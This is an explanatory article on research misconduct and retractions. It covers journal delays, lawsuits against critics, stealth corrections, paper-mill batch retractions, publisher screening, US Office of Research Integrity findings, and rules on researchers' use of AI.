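Critical tweets alone are a poor guide to which papers will be retracted. About 92% of the retracted papers had none. If journals eventually retract 0.2% of papers and the comparison papers are typical, roughly 99 in 100 papers with a critical tweet will never be retracted. Ágnes Horvát, who worked on an earlier study of Twitter and retractions, said in Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) that social media could provide "a useful signal", but specialised institutions should make the decision.

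Journals can act very quickly after press coverage. On 15 August 2025 Retraction Watch wrote about a case report in *Medicine*, a Wolters Kluwer journal, on a man with no symptoms whose heart was in his abdomen. Sleuths believed the authors had taken the images from a 2015 April Fools' joke about "Tin Man syndrome". A week later the journal retracted the report and five other papers with the same corresponding author, Ashraf Basalilah. He then admitted the case was fake, but said someone had supplied the documents as a trap.

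Basalilah stands by the other five papers, which are a harder case. The editor told him by email that the concerns about them were "not enough on their own to justify retraction" but formed a pattern when taken with the fake case. Most of the concerns were about the authors, whose affiliations the journal could not confirm. COPE accepts unverifiable authorship as a ground for retraction, but readers can learn almost nothing from the notices about what was wrong with any one of the five.

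### Six years for two papers

At the other extreme, two papers from the University of Dundee took more than six years. Retraction Watch obtained the emails through a public records request, and they show how that time was spent.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The biochemist Dario Alessi learns of possible image problems in two of his 2005 papers and tells the university |
| January 2019 | Dundee's research integrity group recommends a formal investigation |
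| July 2021 | A panel from the Medical Research Council, with which Alessi was also affiliated, starts work after two years of delay in appointing it, partly during the pandemic |
| December 2022 | The panel decides that the journals should retract both papers |
| June 2023 | Dundee sends the findings to the journals, and *FEBS Letters* assigns an image analyst |
| October 2023 | The *Biochemical Journal* replies that one of the authors has appealed |
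| December 2023 | The *Biochemical Journal* agrees to go ahead |
| July 2024 | The *Biochemical Journal* publishes its retraction |
| October 2024 | *FEBS Letters* publishes its retraction |

About 62 months passed before the findings reached the journals, so the investigations account for most of the wait. The *Biochemical Journal* then took another 13 months and *FEBS Letters* another 16, although they had little left to investigate. *FEBS Letters* didn't answer Dundee's reminders for more than a year, and both journals blamed staff changes for the delays.

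The author who appealed thought the panel's investigation was unfair and objected to the wording of the notice, but the journal kept the wording. The *Biochemical Journal* also spent time looking for the PubPeer comments that Alessi said had alerted him. Retraction Watch could not find any from before 2024 on either paper, so it remains unclear how the concerns arose. Inke Nathke, who handled the case at Dundee, told the journal that how they arose was irrelevant because the data were questionable either way.

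Nathke was right about that, and her argument also applies to the earlier delay. Both notices cite duplicated images, which an editor can often confirm from the published figures without knowing who was responsible. COPE now advises editors not to wait for an employer's investigation in such cases. Other researchers cited the two papers 33 times during those six years. Nathke still defended the journals, saying that in her experience over the previous year they had acted very quickly.

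### When the employer asks

Waiting for employers does not appear to be the main problem, because journals can be slow to act even after an employer has finished investigating. The University of Maryland, Baltimore, finished investigating the biochemist Richard Eckert in January 2020 and concluded that his laboratory's papers contained fabricated and falsified data. A year later its provost wrote to seven journals about 11 papers.

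More than three years after those letters, Retraction Watch reported that journals had corrected three of the papers, retracted two and left six unresolved. The article's list shows one retraction and one expression of concern, so the count of two retractions may be too high. Including papers that came up later, 10 of 17 were still unresolved.

The correspondence shows several different kinds of failure:

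- The editor of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* promised action on three papers the same day. Three years later the journal still hadn't decided, and the employee handling the case had left.
- *Oncotarget* said it had no record of hearing from the university in 2021. Retraction Watch sent it a copy of the letter, and the journal promised "immediate action".
- At *Molecular Carcinogenesis*, outside experts could not tell whether deleted data were an honest error. The publisher, Wiley, asked for more evidence, which the university withheld as confidential.

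The university is partly to blame for the last of these, since editors cannot responsibly retract a paper on evidence that nobody will show them. But the journal only needed to know whether the results were reliable, not whether the error was honest.

### Too few staff, and editors who can't decide

Avenell and colleagues, who reported the 172 clinical trials by a single group, give many reasons for delay. Authors and their employers often fail to reply, and few publishers track complaints or set deadlines. There are also too few people to do the work. In 2024 one publisher's website listed 30 integrity staff for 3,000 journals.

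In one case, the three researchers sent 535 emails about 300 papers to 76 journals. Only 35% of the emails received a reply, and the others had gone unanswered for five months on average. Each journal had about four of the papers on average, and an editor who sees only those might take their faults for ordinary mistakes and miss the pattern across all 300. Avenell and colleagues say that journals and publishers fail to connect such cases.

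Under COPE's guidelines, the editor decides whether to retract a paper, but several editors told the three researchers that they could not make that decision. One had asked the publisher to retract a group of papers, and 11 of them still had no notice after five years. Another, who had approved a retraction long before, wrote, "I have no power I guess in this matter." A third was waiting for the publisher's lawyers and advised against ever asking lawyers for permission because, the editor said, they always refuse.

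The researchers chose these emails, and the publishers' side is missing. A publisher may know of a legal risk that the editor doesn't. But the editor's right to decide has little effect if a committee at the publisher can leave an approved retraction unpublished.

### Why a journal may be right to hesitate

A retraction stigmatizes every co-author, so a wrongful one does serious harm. Even careful accusers can be wrong, as Aquarius and colleagues were about seven of the papers they first flagged. Authors need time to find old data and a fair chance to explain them, and an editor who doesn't allow for this may retract a sound paper.

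Some people who demand a retraction have money at stake. Global Plasma Solutions sells devices that release ions into the air of ventilation systems, and promoted them during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 the Elsevier journal *Building and Environment* published a study that found one of these devices had little effect on indoor air quality. The company's lawyers demanded a retraction and gave the five days' notice that North Carolina law requires before a libel suit. When Elsevier declined, the company sued for $1 billion.

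Retraction Watch's *Defamation suit demanding Elsevier retract paper heads closer to trial* reports that the company suing Elsevier had obtained an email in which the study's senior author suggested "ignoring" some test results that seemed to favour the device. The journal's editor had also told the company that retraction was "impossible" after publication, which is plainly untrue. Still, if publishers retracted papers whenever a company objected, manufacturers could remove research they disliked. A judge ended the case on 22 October 2026 because the company's evidence was too weak for a trial, according to Retraction Watch's *Federal U.S. judge tosses $1 billion defamation lawsuit against Elsevier* (2026).

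These are good reasons to investigate carefully and resist pressure. They don't explain a lost letter or an unanswered email, and they are weaker when the authors' own university has already investigated and asked for the retraction. Bishop thinks that because publishers are so reluctant to retract, the complaints that do succeed deserve to be taken seriously.

### Lawsuits over papers

Publishers usually win such cases. Rhawn Joseph, who claims to have proved that there is life on Mars, sued Springer Nature for $50 billion over a retraction, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2021. But in 2019 a US federal court awarded the fitness company CrossFit $4 million over a study, since retracted, in a journal run by an association that offered competing training programmes. Even a successful defence is expensive, and the ionizer case took Elsevier four years.

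A lawsuit can also push a journal to act. In 2001 a psychiatry journal published "Study 329", a trial that concluded the antidepressant Paxil was safe and effective for teenagers. A 2015 reanalysis found that it was neither. The journal issued its first warning, an expression of concern, only in 2025, shortly after the lawyer George Murgatroyd sued to force a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the consumer law he relied on did not cover a journal article, though Murgatroyd still counted the expression of concern as good news.

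### Suing the people who complain

*Defamation claims arising from research misconduct cases* (2025) reports that researchers under scrutiny have increasingly sued or threatened to sue their critics. They mainly target the people who raised the concerns and the institutions that investigated, and occasionally journals.

The best-known suit involves Data Colada, the blog that exposed the procrastination data. In July 2021 its three bloggers told Harvard Business School that they believed Francesca Gino, a professor there, had manipulated data in several studies. Gino denies it. In August 2023 she sued Harvard, its business school dean and the three bloggers for $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024 after ruling that Gino was a public figure (Ethier, 2026, *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*). American law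 makes it much harder for public figures to win such claims.

The judge also found nothing to suggest that Harvard and the bloggers had agreed to defame Gino, according to Poets&Quants' *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard, Data Colada* (2024). Gino later dropped the bloggers from the case. Although the bloggers had won, a judge ruled that Gino did not have to pay their legal expenses, Byrne (2025) reports in *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*.

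On 2 November 2026 the judge dismissed all eight remaining claims in Gino's case against Harvard, about a month before the trial was due to start. He emphasised that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month she asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract. Harvard's defamation claim, which accuses her of giving investigators a falsified dataset, is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

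In France, the microbiologist Didier Raoult, who popularised hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment, and his colleague Éric Chabrière filed a complaint against Elisabeth Bik and Boris Barbour, who helps run PubPeer. Raoult's lawyer accused Bik of harassment and blackmail. She endured months of abuse on Twitter, where someone published her home address, and more than 1,400 researchers signed an open letter supporting her, according to *Image sleuth faces legal threats*. COMETS, the ethics committee of the French research agency CNRS, said Bik and Barbour were "simply doing their job". Prosecutors in Marseille eventually found too little evidence to charge Bik, according to Chemistry World's *Legal threats, online trolls and low pay*.

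Other critics have also won in court. In 2016 the cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar lost a legal bid to identify an anonymous PubPeer commenter, whom he blamed for losing him a job offer. He has since had 41 papers retracted, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *When Scholars Sue Their Accusers*. In 2026 a North Carolina judge dismissed a suit by the maker of the sweetener Splenda against a scientist who had criticised it, saying the research dispute did not belong in court (Retraction Watch's *Judge dismisses Splenda lawsuit, says courts wrong place for research debate*).

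This record should reassure sleuths only a little. The epidemiologist Chelsea Polis defeated a defamation suit in two courts, but it took nearly two years and many lawyers, and she faced the threat of financial ruin throughout. In an article quoted by the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, she calls for more "anti-SLAPP" laws, which limit the cost of weak suits meant to silence critics by letting judges dismiss them early. Rulings are also a biased sample of legal threats, because a case never reaches a judge if a sleuth deletes a post or a publisher shelves a retraction after a lawyer's letter.

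### Corrections without a notice

In March 2024 René Aquarius, who worked on the haemorrhage studies, noticed repeated patterns in a figure in *Neuroscience Letters*, an Elsevier journal. He posted his concerns on PubPeer, and an author replied that they were checking the original data. A month later the journal's website showed a different figure, with no sign that anything had changed. Aquarius complained, and in July the journal published a correction.

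He and his colleagues looked for other stealth corrections by collecting cases that sleuths had already noticed and searching PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum". *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) lists 131 affected articles published since 2005. Journals had quietly changed images, data, authors' names and ethics statements, and had deleted traces of ChatGPT. But 76 of the 131 articles came from one journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024).

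By February 2026 the list had grown to 163 cases. *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) describes 32 new ones, half of which are papers that the publisher MDPI had moved out of special issues whose guest editors were also authors of the papers. The Directory of Open Access Journals can remove a journal if guest editors co-author too many papers in their own special issues, so moving the papers protected MDPI's journals. MDPI disputes that these moves are stealth corrections, because the scientific content stayed the same. That is a fair point about the science, but readers lost information that could help them tell whether an editor had handled his or her own paper.

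The three new Elsevier cases are more serious because each involved an image that the journal had replaced without a notice. Elsevier told Retraction Watch in 2024, "We do not correct articles without a formal notice". It later retracted all three papers, four to 12 months after someone noticed the change.

The psychologist Julia Rohrer calls stealth corrections "very troubling" but sees no harm in trivial ones, such as one that added her missing middle initial to a paper. Tom Heyman, who has studied published corrections, thinks stealth corrections to content often look more important than the ones journals announce. Nobody knows how common stealth corrections are, because finding one requires a copy of the paper from before the change.

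## What have publishers changed?

Since 2022, large publishers have begun to review whole journals instead of single papers, and to retract dozens or even thousands of papers at a time. Many of these batch retractions are for manipulated peer review or suspicious authorship, not for faulty images or text. Publishers also check manuscripts for signs of fraud before publication, and some of the largest have more than 100 integrity staff. There seems to be no independent measure of how much fraud these checks stop.

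### Hindawi's special issues

The largest clean-up so far was at Hindawi, a publisher of about 200 journals that are free to read and charge authors a fee. Wiley bought it in 2021 for $298 million, according to *Trouble at paper mill*, from the British think tank HEPI. Many Hindawi papers appeared in special issues, collections on one theme run by a temporary guest editor.

Hindawi and Wiley's white paper *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (2023) describes how paper mills exploited special issues. A mill would propose an issue broad enough to take papers on many topics, using an invented or stolen researcher's identity or a real researcher it had paid. It would then submit its own papers, supply favourable reviews from fake or compromised reviewers, and have its guest editor accept the papers. It could also sell places on the author lists.

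Hindawi announced 511 retractions in autumn 2022 and stopped publishing special issues for three months. Staff had first investigated peer review at one journal, then found the same people involved at others, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). In 2023 Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counts 11,486 Hindawi retractions in total, about 3.2% of everything Hindawi published.

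Wiley lost $9 million in revenue in one quarter because it paused Hindawi special issues (Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems*, 2023). It later put the loss for the financial year at $35–40 million and decided to drop the Hindawi name (Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles*, 2023).

Publishers had retracted papers in batches before. BioMed Central retracted 43 in one day in March 2015 over faked peer review, as Grant reported in *Mass Retraction*. Hindawi added a procedure for judging thousands of papers.

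### From a pattern to a batch of notices

A review usually starts with a pattern that is hard to see in a single paper. Taylor & Francis became suspicious of its journal *Bioengineered* in early 2021, according to the publisher's *Dealing with the perils of "paper mills"*. Submissions had jumped, and several groups wanted to change the author lists on papers that had already been submitted or accepted. A late change of authors can mean that someone has sold a place on the paper.

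Other reviews begin with odd citations or images that appear in more than one paper. In November 2026 the *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* retracted a study of diabetic rats whose images had also appeared in 23 unrelated papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026). At *Computers in Biology and Medicine*, the signs included irrelevant citations of work by the papers' authors and reviewers.

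People then check the papers. At Hindawi, at least two assessors with doctorates examined each one, and a third joined if they disagreed. They worked through a questionnaire that covered six kinds of evidence:

- a topic outside the scope of the journal or special issue
- inconsistent descriptions of the research
- a mismatch between the research and the data said to be available
- inappropriate citations
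- meaningless or irrelevant text
- manipulated peer review

Hindawi used software to look for copied reviewer reports and suspiciously fast reviews, and staff also used PubPeer comments that sleuths had collected. Each paper received a score based on these checks, and Hindawi retracted every paper whose score reached a set threshold.

This moves the decision from the journal's editor to the publisher. The white paper argues that the publisher should decide because only it can see records from many journals at once. That answers the complaint that editors who each see four suspect papers miss a pattern across 300. But the white paper doesn't estimate how often the score wrongly marked a sound paper as suspect.

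Elsevier has used outside experts as well as its own integrity team. An "independent Publishing Ethics advisor" requested more than 50 of the 56 retractions at *Ceramics International* (Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns*, 2026). An adviser also requested 10 of the 13 retractions at *Computers in Biology and Medicine*, where an outsider was especially useful because a former co-editor-in-chief was an author of four of the 13 papers (Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC*, 2026).

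Some publishers warn readers while they investigate papers. Taylor & Francis now adds a temporary message to selected papers, and has put one on more than 1,000 *Bioengineered* articles. Elsevier's *Chemosphere* instead published more than 60 expressions of concern in spring 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher slaps 60 papers in chemistry journal with expressions of concern* (2024).

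### What the 2026 batches were for

The table shows retractions at six journals in 2026. Taylor & Francis publishes *Bioengineered* and Elsevier publishes the others.

| Journal | Retractions | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| *Science of the Total Environment* | 165 by September | Suspicious changes of authors, editors' conflicts of interest |
| *Biomedicine and Pharmacotherapy* | 136 by early December | Images, references, changes of authors |
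| *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* | 120 since June | Manipulated peer review |
| *Bioengineered* | 119 in October | Suspected paper mill activity and other integrity concerns |
| *Ceramics International* | 56 by August | Overlapping images, doubtful data, changes of authors |
| *Computers in Biology and Medicine* | 13 in October | Changes of authors, irrelevant citations, self-plagiarism |

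Only one of these cases has a usable breakdown of the reasons for retraction. At *Biomedicine and Pharmacotherapy*, 71 of the 136 retraction notices (just over half) cite images and 48 cite references, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal previously targeted by paper mills has retracted 136 papers* (2026).

The retraction notices at *Science of the Total Environment* mostly concern authorship and editors' conflicts of interest. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that editors who had worked with the authors handled at least 50 of the 165 papers. Together with *Biological Macromolecules* and *Computers in Biology and Medicine*, the journal accounts for 298 of the 609 retractions in the table, nearly half. The main reasons for retraction at these three journals are authorship, citations or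 the handling of peer review.

A paper may still report a real experiment even if someone bought a place on its author list or a friendly editor handled it, so the size of a batch is a poor guide to how many papers contain fabricated results. It is also a poor guide to how many were written with chatbots, because machine-written text is not among the main reasons for any of the six batches.

### Checks before publication

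Publishers would rather reject fake papers before publication than retract them afterwards. In slides from July 2024, Flintoft (2024) of Wiley described the old approach as "publishing based on trust and tradition", in which publishers did minimal identity checks and dealt with fakes by retracting them.

The fullest account of the new approach is *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report by STM, the publishers' trade association. It is based on interviews with 18 people at 13 organisations, so it describes what publishers say they do. Most integrity teams began with two or three people, and some now have more than 100. One publisher used a new tool to screen more than two million submissions in eight or nine months.

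Publishers check manuscripts at several stages. When a manuscript arrives, software examines the authors' email addresses and identifiers, the references, the text and the images, and looks for signs of coordination with other submissions. During peer review, staff look for manipulation. After an editor decides to accept a paper, but before the authors are told, staff can check that the reviews had substance and see what changed during revision. One publisher's tools include detectors for machine-generated text, the image program Imagetwin and a check for retracted papers among the references.

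A paper mill may send one manuscript to several journals at once, and editors at each journal can't see what the others have received. The STM Integrity Hub, a shared screening system launched in 2022, can detect these duplicate submissions. In May 2024 it was screening more than 20,000 submissions a month (*The research integrity hub*, The Scholarly Kitchen, 2024). By September 2025 it was screening 125,000 a month for more than 35 publishers, with 15 tools, and intercepting about 1,000 suspected paper mill submissions (STM, 2025).

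### Does the screening work?

Those 1,000 submissions are 0.8% of the total. AIP Publishing, a member of the Hub, says the number is based on estimates by the participating publishers. Wiley's figures suggest that publishers don't all count the same thing. Retraction Watch reported that Wiley's paper mill tool flagged up to one in seven submissions and that some 270 Wiley journals were rejecting 600 to 1,000 papers a month. The whole Hub intercepts about that many.

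Neither figure shows how many of the rejected papers were fake, or how many fakes got through. STM acknowledges that false alarms remain a problem. A rejected author can submit to a journal that doesn't use the Hub.

The best independent evidence on the checks comes from papers that passed them, and it is discouraging. Elsevier has contributed detection tools to the Hub, yet nearly all of the 120 papers it retracted from the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* had appeared in 2024 and 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*. The screening evidently missed an organised scheme that Elsevier's own staff later uncovered.

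Their investigation also overlapped little with an outsider's findings. Fabian Wittmers, a biologist at Oregon State University, had reported 352 of the journal's papers since April 2025. Only one was among those retracted for manipulated peer review, and the journal had retracted 11 for other reasons. Elsevier may still be working through the rest, and some may be sound. But the investigators and Wittmers seem to have looked for different faults, so neither is likely to have found most of the bad papers.

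In *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*, Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about research on RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. Most of the problem papers they studied were in a small set of journals, many of which had not dealt adequately with concerns raised after publication. Many other papers with text similar to the problem papers also had suspicious images, which suggests that a substantial number of problem papers remain undetected.

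There is better evidence for screening for duplicated images than for publishers' wider systems, because the American Society for Microbiology ran a trial of it. Outsiders could test the wider systems by checking random samples of papers from before and after a publisher introduced these systems. The publisher would have to disclose when each check began and which journals used it.

### Losing a place in the index

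The strongest outside pressure on publishers comes from Clarivate, which runs the citation index Web of Science and calculates journals' impact factors. If Clarivate doubts a journal's quality, it can put the journal on hold and then remove it from the index. Many universities give credit mainly for papers in indexed journals, so authors have a strong reason to submit elsewhere once a journal is removed.

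*Science of the Total Environment* published far fewer articles after Clarivate removed it from its index in November 2025. It published more than 10,000 in 2024, but had published fewer than 1,000 in 2026 by September. Most of its 165 retractions came in August 2026, nine months after the removal.

Clarivate put *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and removed it from Web of Science in 2025. The journal had retracted 86 papers since January 2022 and could have to wait up to two years to return, according to Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup*. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, said it was "disappointed" because it had already acted against the paper mill. The journal stopped taking new submissions in July 2025 to concentrate on the investigation, and it retracted 119 papers in October 2026 (Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts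 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026).

The publisher has a point, because journals will be reluctant to look for bad papers if they could lose their place in the index for cleaning up. But sleuths had been asking why hundreds of *Bioengineered* papers with suspect images had not been retracted, and retractions sped up only after Clarivate removed the journal. That doesn't prove the removal caused the increase, since the investigation began in 2021. Removal also harms researchers who published sound work in the journal.

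Indexes do not always agree. In December 2025 the blogger telescoper (2025) noted in *Yet Another Elsevier Scandal* that *Science of the Total Environment* still seemed to be in Scopus, which Elsevier owns. In October 2026 the US National Library of Medicine put *Scientific Reports*, a large journal that had published the autism bicycle, on hold in PubMed while it re-evaluated the journal.

### Fees, growth and the cost of retracting

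A journal that charges authors to publish earns more when it accepts more papers. In *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (Times Higher Education, 2022), Nick Wise, who investigates research fraud at Cambridge, argues that very fast growth should itself be a warning sign. One Hindawi journal he investigated had grown from about 200 papers a year to more than 2,400.

The *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* published nearly 5,000 articles in 2023 and over 10,300 in 2025. Elsevier did not answer Retraction Watch's question about this increase, but replied that submissions had risen across the industry and that publishers' investment in integrity was "higher than ever". By STM's figures, total research output grew 46% in five years, from 3.9 million papers a year to 5.7 million, while this journal's output more than doubled in two years.

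Even the Hindawi losses were modest for a company of Wiley's size. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023) put Wiley's total revenue for one quarter at $493 million. At that rate, losing $35–40 million is about 2% of a year's revenue. Much of the loss came from pausing special issues rather than from retracting papers. A publisher that retracts a batch of papers and keeps publishing may lose very little, unless an index removes the journal.

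James Heathers, who helped devise the GRIM test, blames Wiley for failing to see the danger. In *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*, he writes that shareholders' lawyers won $3.7 million from the company over the fall in its share price, and that a working integrity programme would have cost less. That is doubtful for a large publisher, since 100 staff would probably cost more than $3.7 million a year.

A Wiley executive wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Addressing paper mills and a way forward for journal security* (2023) that the company took "full responsibility" for what it published and had rebuilt its process for special issues. Publishers also argue that they can't solve the problem alone, because universities and funders reward researchers for publishing a lot. Chris Graf of Springer Nature, who chairs STM's integrity committee, makes this case in STM's press release (2026). That incentive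 explains why people buy papers, but publishers decide how many special issues to run and how carefully to vet the guest editors.

### Notices with little detail

Batch retraction notices often use the same wording for every paper. Hindawi explained that detailed notices would teach paper mills how to avoid detection, and that staff could not have written thousands of individual ones quickly.

As a result, readers may not learn whether the data, the reviewers or the authors were the problem. Authors have the same difficulty, and an honest author can't easily answer evidence that the publisher withholds. Li Jin, who had three papers retracted in the *Biological Macromolecules* batch, told Retraction Watch that he was asking the journal for the specific reasons.

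Among the publishers in Oppenlaender's comparison, the engineering society IEEE has the most retraction notices that explain little. The Retraction Watch Database marks 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions as giving limited or no information. IEEE was also the fastest of the ten publishers, with a median of 41 days from publication to retraction, compared with 4.3 years at PLOS. Oppenlaender told Retraction Watch that IEEE's record shows that fast retraction on a large scale is feasible. However, nearly all of IEEE's retractions were of conference papers, and it achieved this speed with notices that gave readers little explanation.

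Publishers sometimes retract papers by mistake. Oppenlaender counted 98 papers that publishers had reinstated after retracting them, 86 of them at Elsevier, but he does not report how many had been part of a batch.

Publishers can write more informative notices even in a large review. At *Ceramics International*, 43 of the 56 notices refer to PubPeer comments, where readers can see the alleged fault. Hindawi's assessors had completed a questionnaire for every paper, and its white paper made the six kinds of evidence public. Hindawi could have stated which of the six applied to each paper while telling paper mills little they could not already read.

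## What do universities, funders and governments do about the authors?

In the United States, the author's employer investigates. If federal health agencies funded the work, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews the result. Most findings by employers never become public. In 2025 ORI made only two misconduct findings, and it closed another 82 cases without one, although the employer had found misconduct in each. ORI's penalties often include three years of supervised research. The employer decides whether to dismiss the author, and the government can also seek money from the employer.

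### From accusation to decision

The US health department (HHS) has revised Part 93, its rules for institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and related agencies. The new version, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), became binding on 1 January 2026 and sets out four stages:

1. **Assessment.** An official checks whether the allegation describes misconduct, concerns federally funded research, and is credible and specific enough to follow up. If so, the institution must open an inquiry.
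2. **Inquiry.** The institution secures the research records, if possible before the accused researcher hears of the allegation, and takes a first look at the evidence. It has 90 days, or longer if it explains why. It can decide only whether the allegation may have substance, not whether anyone is guilty.
3. **Investigation.** This must start within 30 days and finish within 180, unless ORI allows more time. Investigators interview the accused, the complainant and witnesses, and follow up any signs of further misconduct. The accused then has 30 days to comment on a draft report.
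4. **Decision.** A senior official, who cannot also be the institution's research integrity officer, makes the final decision in writing.

ORI then reviews the case and can make its own finding, reach a settlement or close it. The employer's inquiry and investigation can take ten months even without extensions. An editor who waited for the result would miss the six-month limit that the National Academies committee proposed for nearly all complaints about a single paper.

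### What the employer has to prove

The employer must show that the researcher probably committed misconduct, did so at least recklessly, and departed significantly from accepted practice. Honest error does not count as misconduct. The revised rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

An institution can therefore be certain that a figure is false and still find nobody guilty, for instance because several people handled the files and the institution can't show that any of them altered it. Missing records don't prove misconduct by themselves, but under the rule they count as evidence of it if the researcher deliberately destroyed them after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over.

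The rule generally covers only misconduct from the six years before the allegation. It also covers an older paper if its author used or cited the disputed part during those six years for their own benefit, such as in a grant application. Institutions can also investigate older work if public health may be at risk.

### Why findings stay private

During a case, the institution may identify the accused, the complainant and witnesses only to people who need to know. Walsh and colleagues report that many institutions thought this barred them from warning journals. The revised rule lists journals, editors, publishers and co-authors among those who may need to know. ORI's *Confidentiality Guidance* (2026) adds that an institution may acknowledge unreliable data while a case is open.

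The limit on naming people ends once an institution has made a final finding of misconduct, but the rule does not require the institution to publish anything. Nor does the institution have to tell the person who complained whether an inquiry led to an investigation. HHS had proposed letting ORI publish notices about institutions' cases in which ORI made no finding, but dropped the idea after many commenters objected, citing confidentiality and regulatory overreach.

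Secrecy protects people who turn out to be innocent. Of the 127 cases that ORI closed in 2025 after a full investigation, 43 ended with the employer and ORI agreeing that there was no misconduct. That is a good reason for discretion while a case is open, but not for keeping the other findings private afterwards.

### Two findings in a year

The figures for 2025 come from ORI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and those for 2024 from Mondaq's *Office of Research Integrity Releases 2024 Annual Report*.

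| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| No misconduct found after investigation | 31 | 43 |
| Employer found misconduct, ORI made no finding | 43 | 82 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) usually announces about ten findings a year, and the two in 2025 were the fewest since at least 2006, according to Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026). Employers were still finding misconduct, and the number of cases that ORI left to them nearly doubled. ORI says it leaves a case to the employer when a separate finding is not warranted or the employer has done enough. Staffing may also have contributed to the drop. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) describes turbulence at the office during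 that year's cuts to the federal workforce. The office had about two dozen staff in March 2025.

The six findings in 2024 led to six bans on advising federal health agencies, five supervision plans and five requirements to certify that data in funding applications are genuine. Only two researchers were debarred, or temporarily barred from receiving any federal money. ORI also asked for ten retractions or corrections.

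The first case of 2026 shows how mild the usual penalty can be. ORI found that Daniel Andrade, a former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma, had falsified data in two grant applications from 2019 and 2020. He had relabelled results from a standard cell line as coming from patients' tumours and joined pieces of unrelated blots. For three years, he may do federally funded research only under supervision. But according to his LinkedIn profile, he had worked for a company since 2021, so the restriction may hardly affect him.

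Some penalties are much heavier. The researcher Ariel Fernandez was debarred for 15 years in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NIH Bans Rice University Prof for 15 Years Over Research Fraud*.

### When is AI use misconduct?

Researchers who use a chatbot are still responsible for their work. The National Science Foundation, another large US funder, now defines misconduct to include fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed with AI tools, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. In a notice written with ORI, NIH (2026) warned that altering an image with AI without full disclosure may be falsification. It does not plan to object to responsible uses, such as polishing text where the journal allows it.

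It is less clear whether invented references count as misconduct. The notice said in May 2026 that presenting them "overtly as real" could be data fabrication. ORI's guidance of August 2026 is more cautious. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, it says a made-up reference may not meet the definition of fabricated data unless the references themselves are the data, as in a literature review. Under that guidance, an invented reference could be misconduct in a review article but not in a laboratory study.

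ORI's guidance also says that disclosing the use of AI does not excuse a use that breaks the norms of the field. If an AI tool changes research data, the researcher has to prove that it was an honest error. Researchers might not know that their data has been changed, since some smartphone cameras alter pictures automatically. But ORI says employers need more than an AI detector's result to prove misconduct, which is sensible given how often detectors are wrong.

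An employer can still punish a researcher for invented references under its own code of conduct, because Part 93 allows institutions to set other standards. In July 2026 Retraction Watch listed a news report that an award-winning scholar of Korea had been accused of using citations invented by AI.

### Four institutions and 300 papers

The best evidence on how thoroughly employers check papers comes from one very bad case. Yoshihiro Sato, a neurologist, and Jun Iwamoto, an orthopaedic surgeon, worked in Japan and published research on osteoporosis. Sato admitted fabricating data. In *Ten years later*, Grey, Avenell and Bolland followed 300 papers by Sato, Iwamoto or both. They had reported 292 of these to journals and, in 2017, asked four institutions to examine all the work by their own researchers.

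| Institution | Papers with an author there | Papers it assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Kurume University | 66 | 40 (61%) |
| Hirosaki University | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Keio University | 216 | 56 (26%) |
| Winthrop University Hospital (US) | 36 | 5 (14%) |

Kurume and Winthrop assessed nothing until the three researchers wrote to them. By April 2023, no institution or publisher had assessed 91 of the 300 papers, although journals had retracted 121 of the others.

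Institutions also often reached different conclusions from publishers. Publishers retracted 58 (69%) of the 84 papers that they had assessed and for which the institution had either recommended no action or given an unclear view. Journals had retracted 19 of the 58 before Grey's team received the institutions' reports, none of which mentioned the retraction.

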